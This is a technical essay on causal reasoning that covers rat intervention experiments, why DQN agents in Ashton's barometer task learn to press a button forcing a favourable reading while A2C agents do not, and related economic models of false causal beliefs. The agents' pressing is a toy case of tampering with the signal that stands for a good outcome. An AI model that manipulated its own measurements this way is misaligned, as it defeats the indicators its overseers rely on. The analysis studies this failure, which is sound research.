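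A second experiment compared this arrangement with a causal chain in 40 rats. In the chain, the tone came before the light and the light came before the sugar water, so a rat that took this for a chain of causes should have expected sugar water even after producing the tone itself. During the tone, the rats poked less if they had caused it, and the difference between common cause and chain was not significant. A significant difference appeared only between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone ended. The researchers argue that this was when rats trained on the chain expected sugar water, but the effect would be more convincing if it had appeared in both of the periods analysed.

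*Causal reasoning in rats* (2006), the article these materials accompany, concluded in its abstract that the rats worked out the results of interventions from passive observation alone, in a way that existing associative theories could not explain.

Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, proposed a simpler explanation, that a rat busy with the lever can't easily have its nose in the feeder. Blaisdell and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that rats that caused the noise poked their noses into the feeder as much as their partners did. But they had not recorded in every condition whether the rats were pressing the lever during the sounds. Dwyer and colleagues repeated the procedure with that measurement and found that feeder visits were low where lever pressing was high. They also failed to reproduce the crucial interaction.

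In *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, Dwyer and Burgess (2011) acknowledge that this doesn't rule out causal reasoning in rats. Someone turning on a sprinkler at the front of the house can't bring in the washing at the back, but may still understand that wet windows no longer mean rain. Dwyer and Burgess base their case on Morgan's Canon, a principle in animal psychology that favours the explanation requiring the simpler mental process.

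Bowers and Timberlake tested both explanations with 20 rats, recording behaviour continuously instead of counting it in ten-second blocks. They reproduced the basic effect, in which rats visit the feeder less during a tone they caused themselves (p = 0.003). But the same rats had visited the feeder more than their partners in the ten seconds *before* the tone (p = 0.003), which neither causal reasoning nor competition between responses predicts. Bowers and Timberlake think that biting or grabbing the lever is part of a feeding sequence, in which a hungry rat searches the feeder, turns to the lever and later returns. Rats whose levers did nothing showed a similar dip in feeder visits around the moment they touched the lever, so the tone may not be needed to explain the effect.

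They also found a problem in the original logic, because the light was off during the test. If a rat believed that the light caused both the tone and the food, and could see that it was off, the light would screen off the tone from the food, so the tone should not have made either group expect food. Bowers and Timberlake suggest a graph in which tone, light and food all depend on a cause that the rat can't see. This is even closer to the barometer example, where the dog can't see the pressure.

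The experiments therefore leave it uncertain whether rats reason about interventions. A rat could behave differently after producing a tone without such reasoning, because biting the lever changes its position and motivation. Ashton's dogs have no memory, so their actions don't leave even these differences behind.

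## How value learning comes to favour pressing

The DQN dogs learned to press even though they met the real weather after thousands of presses, because DQN calculates an action's value from its immediate reward and the stored value of the next observation. After a press, that observation is a high reading.

### One-step updates and the replay buffer

DQN is a neural-network version of Q-learning. Q-learning stores an estimate, Q(o, a), of the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a after observing o. After each step it moves that estimate a little way towards a target:

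target = r + γ × max Q(o′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, o′ is the next observation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If the action ends the episode, the target is r. The update is called a *one-step update* because it uses one real reward and takes the rest of the target from the agent's own estimates.

The alternative is the *full return*, the discounted reward that the agent collected up to the end of the episode. Full returns are noisy because each depends on everything that happened later. A one-step target varies less, but it assumes that the next observation contains all the information in the agent's history that is relevant to the future.

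DQN draws its training batches from a store of past steps, the *replay buffer*. In the source code of Stable-Baselines3, the library Ashton used, each record holds an observation, an action, a reward, the next observation and a flag for the end of the episode, but not the previous action. The press that produced a high reading is in the record just before that of the walk, but DQN samples records individually and so doesn't link the press to the walk.

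### What the update does with one press

Suppose the dog currently values leaving without a coat at a high reading at 3.07. The barometer reads low. The dog presses, sees a high reading, leaves without its coat and gets rained on. This adds two records to the buffer:

| Observation | Action | Reward | Next observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Press | −1 | High |
| High | Leave without coat | −8 | None (episode over) |

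When DQN trains on the record of the walk, it lowers the value of leaving without a coat at a high reading. When it trains on the record of the press, its target is

−1 + 0.95 × 3.07 = 1.92

This calculation doesn't include the rain. The record of the press and its target would have been identical if the sun had come out.

The rain can affect the value of pressing only indirectly, by lowering the stored value of a high reading. But the dog also goes for many walks after genuine high readings. Most of those walks are sunny and raise the same stored value again, and the next update passes part of that increase on to the value of pressing.

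With full returns, the dog would credit the press with −1 + 0.95 × (−8) = −8.6 on this occasion and with 6.6 after a sunny walk. These two outcomes are equally likely after a press, so they average to −1, the correct value.

### Two situations under one observation

DQN assigns only one value to leaving without a coat at a high reading, although the true value is 5.12 when the reading is genuine and 0 when it follows a press.

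Other hidden effects of an agent's own actions cause similar problems. *Inferring Time-delayed Causal Relations in POMDPs* (Liang and Boularias, 2021) describes a robot that sees only an image of a door. If it doesn't remember whether it has unlocked the door, it can't explain why the door opens only sometimes. Unlocking changes the door itself, but a press changes only what the dog sees, so the dog no longer knows how reliable its evidence is.

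Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, explain that one-step learning in such cases finds the correct values for a different problem, which they call the *effective MDP*. Its states are the observations, and each behaves like an average of the hidden situations behind it, weighted by how often the agent meets them.

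Their example is a T-shaped maze. The colour of the starting square shows which way to turn at the junction, but the junction looks the same in both cases. In the effective MDP, going up from the junction reaches the goal half the time, whatever the starting colour. In the real maze, going up always reaches the goal after one colour and never does after the other.

In the effective MDP for the barometer, pressing always leads to a high reading, and a high reading brings a moderately good chance of sun, so pressing would be worth something if the world worked that way.

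### When pressing looks better than the coat

The *pressed share* f is the fraction of high readings in the training data that were produced by pressing. If the dog is equally likely to leave without a coat after either kind of high reading, its stored value for doing so will settle at

(1 − f) × 5.12 + f × 0 = 5.12(1 − f)

One-step updates then give pressing at a low reading the value

−1 + 0.95 × 5.12(1 − f)

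Leaving with a coat at a low reading is worth 1.84. DQN estimates this correctly, since the action ends the episode and the target is just the reward. Pressing therefore looks better than the coat when

4.864(1 − f) > 2.84, or f < 0.416

The pressed share can be worked out exactly for a dog that chooses among its four actions at random. Half of its actions end the episode, so it makes two observations per episode on average. One is the initial reading, which is high half the time. The other follows a wait or a press with equal probability. Per episode, this gives

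- 0.50 genuine high readings at the start
- 0.25 genuine high readings after a wait
- 0.50 high readings after a press.

So f = 0.50/1.25 = 0.40, just below the threshold. A high reading then has a stored value of 3.07. Pressing has a value of 1.92, compared with 1.84 for the coat, although the true value of pressing is −1.

Random behaviour is a realistic starting point for DQN. By default, the Stable-Baselines3 version collects 50,000 steps before it starts learning, according to the library's documentation page, *DQN*. The source code shows that it chooses these actions uniformly at random. That is about 25,000 episodes and 12,500 presses. The buffer holds a million steps, more than Ashton's dogs are likely to have taken in 100,000 short episodes, so these early records would have stayed in it throughout training. But the pressed share doesn't stay at 0.40 once the dog starts pressing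 on purpose.

### Why waiting never looks best

Waiting for a high reading is the best strategy, but a one-step learner without memory can't settle on it at any value of f. Write H and L for the stored values of the best action at a high and a low reading. Pressing and waiting both cost 1, and their values are

press: −1 + 0.95 × H

wait: −1 + 0.95 × (½H + ½L)

If H is greater than L, pressing looks better than waiting because it seems to guarantee the better reading. If L is at least as great as H, waiting can't improve on what the dog already has, so it isn't worthwhile. Some other action, such as leaving with a coat, must then be best at a low reading.

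In the random data, waiting has a value of only 1.37, while the true value of waiting for a genuine high reading on the barometer is 2.73. This is partly because the presses have lowered the stored value of all high readings, including genuine ones. The dog therefore overvalues the button and undervalues the strategy it should use. Until f reaches about 0.64, pressing still looks better than waiting, though the coat looks better than both well before then.

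### How sensitive the result is

The difference between 1.92 and 1.84 is small, so details such as the discount factor matter, and it is unclear which discount factor Ashton used. He gives 0.95 in his definition of the problem but says that he used the library's default parameters. The default for both algorithms is 0.99, and the library sets the discount in the learning algorithm, separately from the environment. Unless Ashton changed it, his dogs trained with 0.99.

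He also says that all the networks used the tanh activation function, whereas the documentation lists ReLU as the default for DQN. He gives the length of training in episodes, but the library counts steps. If training lasted 100,000 steps rather than episodes, the random warm-up would have taken up half of DQN's training.

The following table shows how some changes affect the calculation with f = 0.40:

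| Setting | Estimated value of pressing | Value of leaving with a coat | Pressing looks better if f is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashton's tables, discount 0.95 | 1.92 | 1.84 | 0.416 |
| Discount 0.99 | 2.04 | 1.84 | 0.440 |
| No cost for staying in, discount 0.95 | 2.92 | 1.84 | 0.622 |
| Perfect barometer, discount 0.95 | 2.65 | 2.80 | 0.375 |

A perfect barometer makes the dog overvalue pressing more, but it also makes a low reading a better reason to wear the coat. With the random data, the dog then learns to value wearing the coat above pressing. So a larger error in the value of pressing doesn't always make the agent more likely to press.

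Chance also affects which action a dog learns to prefer. The 50,000 random steps contain about 7,800 walks without a coat after a high reading and about 4,700 with a coat after a low one. With samples of this size, the difference between the estimated values of pressing and the coat has a standard error of about 0.10. A dog that learned from these records alone would prefer pressing in about 77% of runs with a discount of 0.95 and about 97% with 0.99. The chance that all 10 dogs would prefer it is about 8% with 0.95 and 74% with 0.99. This suggests that the dogs trained with 0.99, but the evidence is weak because they also learned from later records and a neural network doesn't reproduce averages exactly.

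The same method does less well when pressure persists. The window is then informative, so the dog should learn a separate value for each combination of reading and weather. With random data and a discount of 0.95, one-step updates favour pressing when the reading is low and the sun is out (1.95 against 0.82 for the coat). They favour the coat when the reading is low and it is raining (2.36 against 1.69 for pressing), and another press when the reading is high and it is raining.

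None of Ashton's 10 DQN dogs followed this pattern exactly. The two that also used the window came closest, differing from it only when the reading was low and it was raining. Merging the two kinds of high reading explains why pressing looks attractive, but the random data alone don't predict every choice the dogs made.

### Ashton's explanation

In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton suggests that off-policy learning contributes to the mistake, as does mixing genuine and forced high readings in the replay buffer. He thinks DQN credits policies that press with rewards earned by policies that don't.

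The mixing does happen, but it lowers the estimated value of pressing. If the buffer contained no walks after a press, f would be 0 and the estimate would be 3.86. At f = 0.40, it is 1.92. Only the disappointing walks after a press lower the estimate. The one-step update raises it by using the value of a high reading regardless of what caused the reading.

Ashton's point about misplaced credit is similar, but a one-step method misplaces the credit even if it learns only about the policy it is following. For example, an on-policy dog that has learned to wait for a high reading might press only rarely, as an experiment. Nearly all its high readings are genuine, so it correctly values them at 5.12. When it does press, a one-step update gives the press a target of 3.86, while waiting is worth 2.73, so learning on-policy has made the button more tempting.

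He suggests that A2C succeeds because it learns only about its current policy, which implicitly contains the action history. This is true of a policy that never presses. But A2C must also learn that pressing the button is a bad idea, which depends on how it evaluates the occasional press.

### What A2C does differently

The documentation for the other algorithm, Stable-Baselines3's *A2C*, says that by default it updates every five steps and calculates returns over as many of those steps as possible. Early pre-release documentation lists the same defaults, so they probably applied when Ashton ran his experiment. If an episode ends within the five steps, A2C uses the rewards the dog received. If the episode is still running, A2C adds its stored value for the current observation in place of the rewards still to come.

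Most barometer episodes are short enough to end in time. If a dog always leaves as soon as the barometer reads high, a press on any of the first four steps gets its full return, because the walk is included. Only a press on the fifth step relies on the stored value of a high reading, so A2C makes the one-step error for about one press in five.

The effect is easiest to see in a dog that dresses by the barometer and occasionally tries something else at a low reading. With a discount of 0.95, its choices there have these average values:

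| Choice at a low reading | One-step update | A2C with five steps | Full return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press, then leave without a coat | 3.86 | −0.03 | −1.00 |
| Wait one period, then dress by the barometer | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Leave with a coat | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 |

A2C still overvalues pressing by almost a full point, but it correctly ranks waiting higher, whereas a one-step learner in the same position would favour pressing. All 10 of Ashton's A2C dogs adopted the waiting strategy when pressure was hidden and independent.

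The length of the return is therefore enough to explain why the algorithms split, without the replay buffer or off-policy learning. It also explains why A2C settled on waiting in particular, which a one-step learner can't do. I find this more convincing than Ashton's explanation, but his experiment doesn't rule it out, because DQN and A2C differ both in the length of the return and in their use of replay and off-policy learning.

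### Earlier work on learning without memory

Researchers had known since the 1990s that one-step methods could fail when an agent couldn't see the full state. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, pointed out that reinforcement-learning theory covered only fully observed problems, although many real tasks were only partly observed. They proposed a framework for learning without estimating the hidden state, which allowed policies that choose actions partly at random.

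Randomness can help an agent without memory when different situations look the same to it, but the agent can solve the barometer problem by waiting for a high reading, which requires neither memory nor randomness.

Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, warned that Q-learning may stop being effective in partially observed problems. Adding memory wasn't an easy solution at the time, because methods that estimate the hidden state were, they wrote, notorious for needing a lot of computation. So it was worth asking how well an agent could do without memory if it learned differently.

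John Loch and Satinder Singh (1998) had encouraging results with Sarsa(λ). Sarsa is an on-policy relative of Q-learning that uses the stored value of the action the agent takes next, instead of the highest stored value. The number λ sets how much the update relies on stored values. Setting λ = 0 gives a one-step update, λ = 1 uses the full return, and values in between give a weighted mixture.

*Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that Loch and Singh often got very good results this way. It says Q-learning performs poorly because it strongly assumes that the observation is the full state, while methods like Sarsa(λ) succeed because they focus more closely on total reward. This supports the explanation based on returns. But Sarsa(λ) is also on-policy, so its success doesn't distinguish between the two explanations any better than A2C's does.

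Allen and colleagues' theoretical argument comes closer to separating them. They analyse the values of a fixed policy using data generated by that policy, with no off-policy learning. Even then, one-step learning and full returns can converge to different values in a partially observed environment. Allen and colleagues use this difference to detect missing information.

### A test that would separate the explanations

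The two explanations make different predictions about an on-policy agent that uses one-step updates. If replay and off-policy learning cause the mistake, this agent should avoid the button. If one-step updates cause it, the agent should make the same mistake and value pressing more highly than waiting. It might not press in every period of training, because the pressed share rises as it presses and the coat may then look better for a while. But unlike A2C, it should never settle on waiting.

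Sarsa(λ) would be a good choice for this test because the experimenter could vary λ and leave everything else alone. In the simplest version of the barometer problem, a press leads to a high reading and then a walk, so its average value for a dog that otherwise waits is

−1 + (1 − λ) × 0.95 × 5.12

This exceeds the 2.73 from waiting only if λ is below about 0.23. So a dog that has learned to wait should be drawn to the button at λ = 0 but not at λ = 0.5. If dogs avoid the button equally well at both settings, the explanation based on returns is wrong.

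The experimenter would have to make sure the dog keeps trying the button. Early in training, before the dog has learned what to do at a high reading, pressing looks much worse than putting on the coat under either kind of update. An agent that stops exploring then might never press again and would seem to have passed the test. Taking a random action 5% of the time would prevent this. Setting A2C to one step between updates would be easier, but its default settings include no bonus for continued exploration.

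The reverse test would keep DQN's replay buffer and off-policy learning but lengthen its returns. Current versions of Stable-Baselines3 have a setting for return length, which defaults to one step. With five-step returns, DQN should keep pressing if Ashton is right, but mostly stop if the one-step update causes the pressing. Anyone running this test would also need to restore the 50,000 random steps at the start, since the current default is 100.

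No one appears to have published either test on the barometer problem.

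## How acting on the belief changes the evidence for it

Pressing looks better than the coat only while the pressed share f is low enough, and f depends on how often the dog presses. The dog's pressing therefore changes the data it uses to estimate the value of pressing. Economists have studied the same feedback loop in people who act on a wrong causal model.

### The dieter's dilemma

In *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations*, the economist Ran Spiegler (2016) modelled a decision maker who fits a possibly wrong causal graph to accurate long-run data, including data on what earlier decision makers did. Spiegler calls one example the dieter's dilemma in his lecture slides *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (2017).

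A person decides whether to take a dietary supplement. Half of all people are healthy, whether they take it or not. A certain blood chemical is abnormal only in people who are unhealthy and don't take the supplement, so the supplement normalises the chemical without improving anyone's health. Good health is worth 1 and taking the supplement lowers the payoff by k, which may include the trouble of taking it, so the best choice is never to take it.

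Let a stand for the action, c for the chemical and h for health. The true graph is a → c ← h, because the supplement and health both affect the chemical. The dieter believes the graph is a → c → h. The supplement corresponds to the press in the barometer example, the chemical to the reading and health to the hidden state.

The dieter works out the chance of good health after each action as

p(h | a) = Σ p(c | a) × p(h | c)

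where the sum runs over the two levels of the chemical. Both factors on the right are accurate. The product is wrong because it assumes that the chemical screens off the supplement from health. In fact, among people with a normal level, everyone who doesn't take the supplement is healthy, but only half of those who take it are.

The size of the error depends on how many people take the supplement. If their share is s, the people with a normal level are the healthy half of the population plus the unhealthy people who take the supplement. The chance that someone with a normal level is healthy is therefore

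0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5s) = 1/(1 + s)

Nobody with an abnormal level is healthy. Taking the supplement guarantees a normal level, while people who don't take it have a normal level half the time. The dieter therefore concludes that the supplement raises the chance of good health from ½ × 1/(1 + s) to 1/(1 + s), where s is the share of people who take it. This apparent benefit is 0.5 if nobody takes the supplement and 0.25 if everybody does, although the supplement has no effect on health.

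### Personal equilibrium

Suppose the supplement costs 0.4. If nobody takes it, its apparent benefit of 0.5 exceeds the cost and people should start. If everybody takes it, the apparent benefit is only 0.25 and they should stop. The two choices look equally good when

1/(2(1 + s)) = k, or s = (1 − 2k)/2k

This share lies between 0 and 1 for costs between 0.25 and 0.5. At k = 0.4 it is 0.2/0.8, so a quarter of people take the supplement. They believe it raises their chance of good health from 40% to 80%, although the chance is 50% either way.

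Spiegler calls such a balance a *personal equilibrium*. In it, a person fits a wrong causal model to the data their own behaviour generates, and that behaviour is optimal under the resulting beliefs. The formal definition adds small random deviations, or trembles, because an action that nobody takes would otherwise produce no data. With a correct model, the value of an action doesn't depend on how often people take it, so one person's choice can be analysed without looking for an equilibrium.

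In this range, a cheaper supplement does more harm because so many more people take it. The average loss per person is the cost, k, times the share who pay it, which comes to 0.5 − k. The loss is 0.1 at a cost of 0.4 and 0.2 at a cost of 0.3. A further price cut reduces the loss only below a cost of 0.25, when everyone takes the supplement.

The dieter could avoid all this by comparing the health of people who take the supplement with that of people who don't. Spiegler suggests this might not happen because the dieter's model draws attention to some correlations and away from others, and because data linking the supplement to health may be hard to get. The comparison also needs a reasonably large sample, since health may differ between small groups by chance.

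Spiegler (2014), the working-paper version of the 2016 article, describes how missing data alone could produce the false graph. Suppose every row of a large spreadsheet records the chemical and either the action or the person's health, but never both. A natural way to fill each gap is to draw a value from other rows with the same level of the chemical. The completed spreadsheet then fits a → c → h exactly, even if the person who filled it in never thought about causes.

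DQN's replay buffer has much the same gap, since no single record contains both the press and the weather on the walk.

### The same formula in the dog

On average, the one-step target for pressing at a low reading is

−1 + 0.95 × Σ P(o | press) × V(o)

where o is the next reading and V(o) is its stored value. As in the dieter's formula, the first factor is the chance of an intermediate result given the action, and the second is what usually follows that result, whatever produced it. The parallel is an inference from the two formulas. Neither Spiegler's article nor Ashton's paper draws it. It also has a limit, since the dieter responds to settled long-run frequencies while DQN updates its estimates as the data come in.

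Suppose that pressure is independent from one period to the next. The dog leaves without a coat whenever the barometer reads high. When it reads low, the dog presses with probability q and otherwise leaves with its coat. Half of all episodes start with a genuine high reading, and in a share q of the other half, the dog forces a high reading by pressing. The forced share of high readings is therefore q/(1 + q), and the stored value of a high reading is 5.12/(1 + q). The denominator has the same form as in the dieter example.

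| Share of low readings at which the dog presses | Pressed share f | Stored value of a high reading | Estimated value of pressing | Value of leaving with a coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.12 | 3.86 | 1.84 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 3.41 | 2.24 | 1.84 |
| 71% | 0.416 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 2.56 | 1.43 | 1.84 |

If the dog always presses the button, its data come to include many disappointing walks, until the coat looks better. The button looks better if the dog never presses it, because then all the high readings it sees are genuine. The coat and the button look equally good when the dog presses at about 71% of low readings, or 78% if the discount factor is 0.99.

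The bad walks therefore correct the belief only until the estimated value of pressing falls to that of the coat. The dog then has no further reason to stop pressing. At that point it still values pressing at 1.84, although the true value is −1. It earns 2.47 per episode, but would earn 3.48 if it dressed by the barometer and never pressed.

Choices like these contain information about the causal model behind them. Ellis and Thysen (2021), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, show how an analyst can infer a person's causal graph from the probability that the person chooses each option.

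### Why the learner may switch back and forth

DQN can't settle at 71%, because apart from random exploration it always takes the action with the highest estimate, so it can only press at every low reading or at none. While it presses, the estimate for pressing drifts down towards 1.43 and eventually falls below 1.84. The dog then switches to the coat, genuine high readings make up more of its new data, and the estimate for pressing rises again. This can happen without any new presses, because when DQN samples an old record of a press, it recalculates the target with the current value of a high reading, and the target rises as that value recovers.

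The length of the agent's memory determines how far the estimate swings. In a short buffer, recent behaviour soon dominates, and the pressed share can move most of the way between 0 and 0.5. In a long buffer, the share stays close to the balance point, but small movements around it can still change which action ranks highest.

The 2014 working paper has a case with the same structure. A government chooses between austerity and expansion. Growth is high half the time under either policy, and public debt is high only when expansion coincides with low growth. The government values expansion at 1 and high growth at some weight w, and wrongly believes that low debt causes growth. If it always chooses expansion, it sees high debt go with low growth and concludes that austerity is better, provided w is above 2. If it always chooses austerity, debt is always low and the apparent gain from austerity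 shrinks to w/4. When w is between 2 and 4, neither policy is stable, and the only personal equilibrium mixes the two.

Ashton's results don't look like such a mixture. All 10 DQN dogs pressed at low readings when he evaluated them, and their average of 2.05 fits constant pressing (2.06) much better than the balance (2.47). But he reports only the strategies at the end of training, so his results can't show whether the dogs had settled on pressing or were going through a phase of it.

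If each dog kept switching and spent 71% of its training in a pressing phase, the chance of finding all 10 in that phase would be about 3%, or about 9% with a discount factor of 0.99. These odds are low enough to raise doubts about the switching explanation. A learner that stored exact averages of everything in its buffer, starting from the 50,000 random steps, would abandon the button after roughly 1,500 episodes of constant pressing, or 5,100 with the higher discount factor. Ashton trained his dogs for 100,000 episodes.

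One possible explanation is that the stored values weren't averages. Implementations of DQN commonly use a Huber loss, a measure of error that limits the influence of large misses. This moves the estimate from the average towards the most common outcome. If half of all high readings are forced, 66% of the walks that follow are sunny. The average reward without a coat is 2.56, but a Huber loss with the usual threshold of 1 would put the estimate at about 7.5, close to the full reward of 8 for a sunny walk. Pressing would then have a value of about 6.1, compared with 3.8 for the coat at a low reading, and the dog would keep pressing however many bad walks followed.

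That would explain the 10 out of 10 result without relying on luck. It would also mean that the 41.6% threshold and the 71% balance apply to a learner that stores averages, rather than to the dogs Ashton trained. Checking the strategies periodically during training would show whether they switched. Replacing the Huber loss with squared error would show whether the loss was responsible.

### Beliefs that the feedback never contradicts

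Spiegler's working paper distinguishes personal equilibrium from the more familiar self-confirming belief, which survives because nobody tries the action that would refute it. The government in his model sees plenty of relevant data and misreads it. The dog also keeps seeing evidence against its belief, since every second walk after a press is rainy.

For beliefs that really do escape refutation, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, define a *steady state*. Their agent has probabilities over several possible causal models and can act by intervening on variables and observing what follows. A steady state is a pair made up of the agent's beliefs and an action that meets two conditions:

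- The action is optimal under those beliefs, counting both its immediate payoff and the value of anything the agent expects to learn from it.
- Whatever the action produces in the real world, under any circumstances that can occur, observing it leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged.

The agent will then repeat the action forever. Nothing in the definition requires the beliefs to be true.

Their example is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before every sunrise because it believes the sun wouldn't rise otherwise. Under this belief, performing the ritual is worth 9 and skipping it is worth 0. The sun rises every morning, as the tribe expects. Skipping the ritual once would expose the mistake, but the tribe is certain of its model and so sees nothing to learn from skipping it.

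In the cobra bounty example, acting on a false belief leads to its correction. In the familiar story, a governor in colonial India pays for dead cobras, and people start breeding them for the money. In the formal version, the governor expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, so he introduces it. He gets −5 because the snake population grows instead of vanishing. His model can't explain this, so he abandons it and withdraws the bounty. The governor learns because the action that seems best under his false model also tests that model, unlike the tribe, which chooses the only action that can't test its own.

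Pressing the button resembles the bounty in that each press tests the belief. The mistake can still survive in DQN because the one-step update for the press leaves out the weather on the walk. A dog that wrongly believed the button caused rain would be more like the tribe. It would never press, so nothing it saw would correct the belief.

Halpern and colleagues also prove that repeated choice always ends in a steady state if there is no randomness and the agent's initial beliefs allow for the true model. With randomness, it may not. Suppose an agent considers two models. In one, the right-hand option succeeds 75% of the time and the left-hand option 50%. In the other, the figures are reversed. In reality, both options succeed 50% of the time. If the agent keeps choosing the right-hand option, the 50% success rate it observes is evidence for the second model, under which the left-hand option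 is better. But once it switches to the left-hand option, the same success rate is evidence for the first model, so the agent eventually switches back and continues alternating forever.

The dog's predicted switching looks similar but has a different cause. In this example, the success rates never change, and the agent switches because none of the models it considers is true. The dog would switch because its own presses had changed what a high reading is worth.

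An agent might escape a steady state if it suspected that its models were incomplete. Halpern and colleagues add a version in which the agent puts some value on being surprised. This agent explores mainly when its known options look poor, so a tribe that expects 9 every day has little reason to explore.

### Habits that create their own correlations

A learned policy can also produce a correlation that holds only while the agent follows that policy. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this *policy confounding*. It occurs when the agent's simplified description of its situation predicts one reward or next state under its usual behaviour, but predicts another when an intervention puts the agent into a situation with the same description. In their notation, the first condition is

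R(Φ(s), a) ≠ R(do(Φ(s)), a)

where Φ(s) is the part of the state s that the agent pays attention to, and both rewards are those expected under its current policy. The intervention covers every state that matches the description, including those the agent normally never visits.

Their main experiment uses a maze in which a green or purple signal at the start shows which of two goals is correct. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. Unlike Ashton's dogs, the agent has access to its past observations, so it could remember the signal. But once it has learned to take one path after green and another after purple, its location shows which signal it received, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward.

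Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one path to the other. They trained agents 10 times with each of two algorithms, PPO and DQN. Agents trained with PPO, an on-policy method, at first improved in both the normal and the icy maze. As they settled into their habits, their performance on the ice fell because they went to the wrong goal after slipping. DQN agents with a buffer of 100,000 steps continued to do well in both mazes. Those with a buffer that held only the last 10,000 steps also got worse on the ice, because the buffer filled with steps that reflected their recent habits.

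To check that forgetting was the cause, the researchers switched the remembered signal from green to purple and measured how much PPO's choices changed. Near the goal, the switch had a strong effect after 10,000 training steps but no effect after 100,000.

These results reverse Ashton's pattern, in which DQN made the mistake and the on-policy algorithm avoided it. The results differ because of what the agents could observe. In the maze, a mixture of old and new experience keeps the agent from forgetting that the signal matters. The dog's observation in the barometer problem never includes its last action, and more varied experience can't supply that information. This makes it harder to blame off-policy learning or the replay buffer in general. However, the maze doesn't directly test mistaken pressing, and Suau and colleagues leave open how often policy confounding occurs in realistic settings.

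Even Ashton's successful A2C dogs have a habit of this kind. A dog that waits for a high reading never presses the button, so under its own policy a high reading is good evidence of sun. Its good results depend on nobody else pressing the button either. If a visitor did, the dog would still leave without its coat, even though the high reading would no longer be evidence of sun.

### When acting protects against the error

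Acting on a wrong causal model can remove the harm the error would otherwise cause. *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* (Spiegler, 2021) describes a case in which a decision maker gets the direction of causation wrong but still chooses exactly as well as someone who has it right.

One of his examples is forecasting inflation. People observe how fast the money supply is growing and forecast inflation from it. Inflation then affects employment, but to the extent that people expected the inflation, the effect is weaker:

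employment = inflation − λ × forecast + noise

The coefficient λ measures how much of the effect the forecast offsets, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The forecasters get the direction of causation backwards when they believe that employment independently drives inflation.

If money growth points to inflation θ above its average, the correct forecast is θ. Spiegler shows that the mistaken forecasters choose

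θ / (1 + τ(1 − λ))

where τ is the variance of the noise in inflation divided by the variance of the noise in employment. Suppose the two variances are equal and θ is 4 percentage points. With λ = 0, the forecast is only 2 points above average. With λ = 0.5 it is about 2.7 points, and with λ = 1 it is 4 points, which is correct.

The protection works because the forecasters' behaviour makes their false assumption true in the data. They assume employment is unrelated to money growth and to their own forecast. If the forecast fully offsets expected inflation, employment depends only on the part of inflation they failed to predict, plus noise. That part is unrelated to money growth and to the forecast, so their assumption does no harm. An outside observer with the same theory, whose forecasts had no effect on employment, would forecast inflation incorrectly.

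The condition is the same in the general version of the model, where the action may also affect the first outcome. The action must fully offset that outcome's effect on the variable that the decision maker mistakes for a cause. Spiegler also tests each half of the error separately. People who reverse the causal arrow but realise that their action affects the supposed cause choose correctly whatever the value of λ. Acting gives no protection if people have the arrow right but overlook their own influence on the cause, and the error grows with that influence. These results assume linear relationships and normally distributed noise, and Spiegler expects the same misperceptions to do more harm when those assumptions are dropped.

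In *Behavioral Causal Inference*, Spiegler (2023) derives upper limits on how much people lose in equilibrium when they estimate the effect of their actions while controlling for the wrong variables.

The dog has no such protection, because it assumes a high reading means the same thing no matter who caused it. Each press adds a case in which that assumption is false.

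## Learning from records of someone else's actions

A dog that remembers whether it has just pressed the button can value forced and genuine high readings separately, which corrects the mistake in Ashton's simplest setting. Even with this memory, the dog can learn a second mistake from records of someone else's presses.

### An owner who corrects the dial

In an invented example, the dog's owner has a second instrument that shows the true pressure, which has a 75% chance of staying the same from one period to the next. Whenever the pressure is high but the barometer reads low, the owner presses the button, then goes out without a coat in the next period. The owner never presses it at any other time. The owner presses because they dislike leaving the dial wrong, although under Ashton's rewards it would be better to skip the press and leave at once.

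The dog has a long record of the readings, the presses, the coats and the weather on each walk. The record doesn't include the second instrument. In it, sun follows

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%

of the presses that the owner made at a low reading. If the dog presses at every low reading, the pressure is high only 10% of the time when it does so, and the chance of sun afterwards is 34%.

With the discount factor of 0.95, the record gives pressing and then leaving without a coat the value

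−1 + 0.95 × (0.70 × 8 − 0.30 × 8) = 2.04

The true value for the dog is

−1 + 0.95 × (0.34 × 8 − 0.66 × 8) = −3.43

The dog knows from its own walks that leaving with a coat at a low reading is worth 1.84, so it presses and does 5.27 worse each time.

The dog goes wrong because pressure is a confounder in the record. It affected both the owner's presses and the weather, and the dog can't see it. The calculation has none of the faults of one-step learning, since the record includes every press and what followed, up to the walk, and the calculation uses the full return. A longer record would only make the 70% estimate more precise.

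The size of the error depends on how strongly pressure persists:

| Chance that pressure stays the same | Sun after the owner's presses | Sun if the dog presses at every low reading | Value of pressing in the record | True value for the dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 70% | 34% | 2.04 | −3.43 |
| 90% | 82% | 24% | 3.86 | −4.89 |

If each period's pressure is independent of the last, the owner's knowledge doesn't help predict the weather on the walk, so the record is harmless.

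The dog's choice also depends on where it gets its value for the coat. Suppose the owner wears a coat only when the pressure is low. Sun follows in only 10% of those cases, so the coat's value estimated from the record is 2.80 instead of 1.84. A dog that took its values for both the coat and pressing from the record would overestimate both. It would wear the coat, which is the right choice, but it would base that choice on wrong values. If the chance that pressure stays the same exceeds about 81%, even this dog would press.

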